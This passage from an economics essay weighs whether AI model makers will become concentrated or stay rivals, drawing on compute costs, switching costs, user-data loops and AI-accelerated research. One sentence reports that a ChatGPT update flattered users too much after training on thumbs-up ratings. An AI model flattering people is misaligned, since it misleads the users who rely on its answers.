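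In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

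These statements are consistent if companies use much of their compute on experiments to find better algorithms, and less on the final training of each model. A rival that learns of a new algorithm can then use it without repeating the experiments. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, the rival has to pay for its own experiments.

### Scarce chips and power

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, but its costs rose faster, and it went from an operating profit to a loss. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Nolan reported that the company attributed this mainly to buying compute at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts.

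According to figures from Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute cost in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, so its compute cost rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of extra compute, compared with an average of 48 cents in the second quarter. Some of the extra compute was for research, so 80 cents is not the cost of serving one more customer. Anthropic was in the same position as the electric utilities in Arthur's example, whose costs rose as they ran out of good dam sites.

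The shortages go beyond chips. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back growth.

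Local limits on electricity can be tight even where a country has enough overall. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes Ireland, where data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024. The regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their own demand.

The shortage of computing capacity probably hurt Anthropic more than its best-supplied rivals in 2026, because Anthropic grew faster than its contracts allowed for. Google, which designs its own chips and owns its data centres, was less exposed. A large company that had planned for such growth might have avoided the problem.

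When chips are scarce, long contracts can give the leader an advantage, because newcomers can't buy the chips that a company like Anthropic has reserved. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and plans to run its own data centres. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes access to compute as critical to Anthropic's success. But the company will owe much of the money it has committed even if its customers leave.

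### What keeps customers

A chatbot that remembers its user's job, family and writing style is more useful to that user than a new one, so stored memory is a switching cost. This memory is fairly easy to move, however. A user can ask the old chatbot to write out what it has stored and paste the text into the new one, and Anthropic lets users import memories from rival chatbots this way. Years of conversations and files are harder to transfer. Still, most people can try a second chatbot for free without giving up the first.

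Developers lose more when they change supplier. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) lists workflows, prompt libraries and extra training on a company's own data as reasons the change can be costly. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so someone has to test it again.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on tokens, a rival is 20% cheaper, and moving would cost $150,000 in engineers' time. The move would pay for itself in nine months. By then the current supplier may have released something just as good, so waiting is reasonable. A company that spends $10 million a year would recover the same $150,000 in less than a month. Fixed switching costs therefore matter less as customers use more AI, and agents that can rewrite and test prompts may lower them.

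This may be why customers often stay with one maker but not with one model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while use of rival makers' models did not clearly fall. Two new Google models gained users quickly without visibly drawing them from other models. His study follows only a few releases, so other events could have affected the pattern, but Demirer and colleagues later found similar results with more data.

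In the Menlo survey, only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Market shares can still change quickly because the market is growing. For example, if a maker has 24% of a market that then triples in size, and it wins 48% of the new spending, its share rises to 40% without any customer changing supplier.

Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. But Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or stop with little or no notice, and that Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue in the third quarter alone.

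Some customers have already switched providers. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A model maker that expands into its customers' markets can therefore drive some customers to its rivals, which is a form of negative feedback.

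A firm that uses several models can more easily leave any one of them. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that they were experimenting with the others. A firm's second model could come from the same maker as its first, so these figures overstate how many firms had a second supplier ready.

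Fradkin found a more even mix in popular coding apps such as Cline, where Claude and Gemini models both had many users. Those apps let each user pick a model, so the mix may reflect different users choosing different models more than individual users using several models.

Switching costs affect how much harm sellers prevent, as well as prices. In Burnat and Davidson's theoretical model, a customer who can't easily leave has less reason to watch for harm, so the seller has less reason to prevent it. In their numerical example, reducing the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers the expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27.

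### Learning from users

A popular model could improve faster because its maker sees more conversations. Zhang and Zhang (2026) assume this loop in *Beyond Private or Public*, a theory in which a company's data grows with its number of users and helps to tip the market. They do not measure how strong the loop is.

Companies have reported both good and bad results from training on user feedback. Cursor said in September 2025 that it had trained a model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Some of that gain probably came from holding back doubtful suggestions, but it is still a measurable improvement from user data. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people too much. It later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

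The user-data loop is probably weakest in the developer market, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. DeepSeek and xAI started with far fewer users than OpenAI, but a lack of user data did not stop them from making popular models. DeepSeek reached 20% of OpenRouter's tokens at its peak, and xAI took the lead there. A lack of user data might be a greater obstacle to making agents, because records of failed long tasks could be valuable and hard to obtain elsewhere.

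### AI that speeds up AI research

Research may create a stronger feedback loop. If the leader's best model helps its researchers build the next one, its lead in capability could grow even without data from its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this loop. The prospectus is good evidence of what the company expects, though not of what will happen.

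The most direct evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

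The assessment supports the claim that AI can speed up AI research, but it covers only one company, so it does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. To see why a comparison matters, suppose companies A and B each improve their models by 1 point a month, and B is three months, or 3 points, behind A.

| What happens next | B's gap in points | B's gap in months |
|---|---|---|
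| Both companies double their speed on the same day | 3 | 1.5 |
| Each doubles its speed when its own model reaches the same level | 6 | 3 |
| Only A ever doubles its speed | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

In the middle case, B follows the same path as A, three months later. But customers compare the models on sale today, and by that comparison A's advantage has doubled. B could narrow the gap by using A's published models in its own research, while A could widen it by keeping its best models for internal use. A could also improve faster than B does at the same stage if its larger sales paid for more experiments.

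A wider gap would affect market shares only if customers cared about it. METR measured progress on tasks with a clear definition of success, but much office work is harder to specify. Developers who were content in 2025 with a model well below the best might not pay for the best one even if its lead grew. Companies that hand whole projects to agents might, because a small difference in reliability compounds over many steps. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time, compared with about 36% for an agent that completes each step correctly 98% of the time.

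### Where the two cases part

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra argue that the makers of large general-purpose models have strong economies of scale and scope, and they warn that the market could tip toward concentration. They also worry about companies that control several stages of the business.

European competition authorities share that concern, according to Marciniak. In 2024 they said that companies might use compute, cloud services, data and access to customers to shut out rivals, and that switching costs might create lock-in. A company with its own cloud can reserve scarce chips for itself, give developers credits and build its model into software that people already use. Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and data centres, and competes with it. Such a company could win even if popularity gave its model no advantage.

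The case for continued rivalry is that leaders have changed, prices for any given level of capability have collapsed, and open models give customers an alternative. Even Anthropic, the fastest-growing company, lost about $600 million in revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026. Marciniak agrees that cheaper models and rented cloud capacity make entry easier, but points out that entrants still depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services.

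Both sides can accept all these facts, because they disagree mainly about what will happen next. The table lists measurements that would help to decide which side is right.

| Measurement | Would favour concentration | Would favour rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Time a rival needs to match the leader's best model | It lengthens as AI does more of the research | It stays at a few months or shortens |
| Cost of catching up | Close to what the leader spent | A small fraction of that |
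| Spending on the most capable models | It grows as a share of the total | Customers settle for cheaper models |
| Leader's share of new spending | Larger than its existing share | Smaller than its existing share |
| Agent customers who move when a rival is clearly better | Few | Many |
| What the largest maker pays for compute | Less than its rivals | As much as its rivals, or more |

Evidence up to 2026 on the leader's share of new spending points to rivalry, at least among developers. There is least evidence about workplace agents, where adoption costs are highest and a more capable model may be worth the most. To measure the leader's share there, researchers would need records of what the same companies pay each maker over several years, which marketplace token counts and a single company's accounts don't provide.
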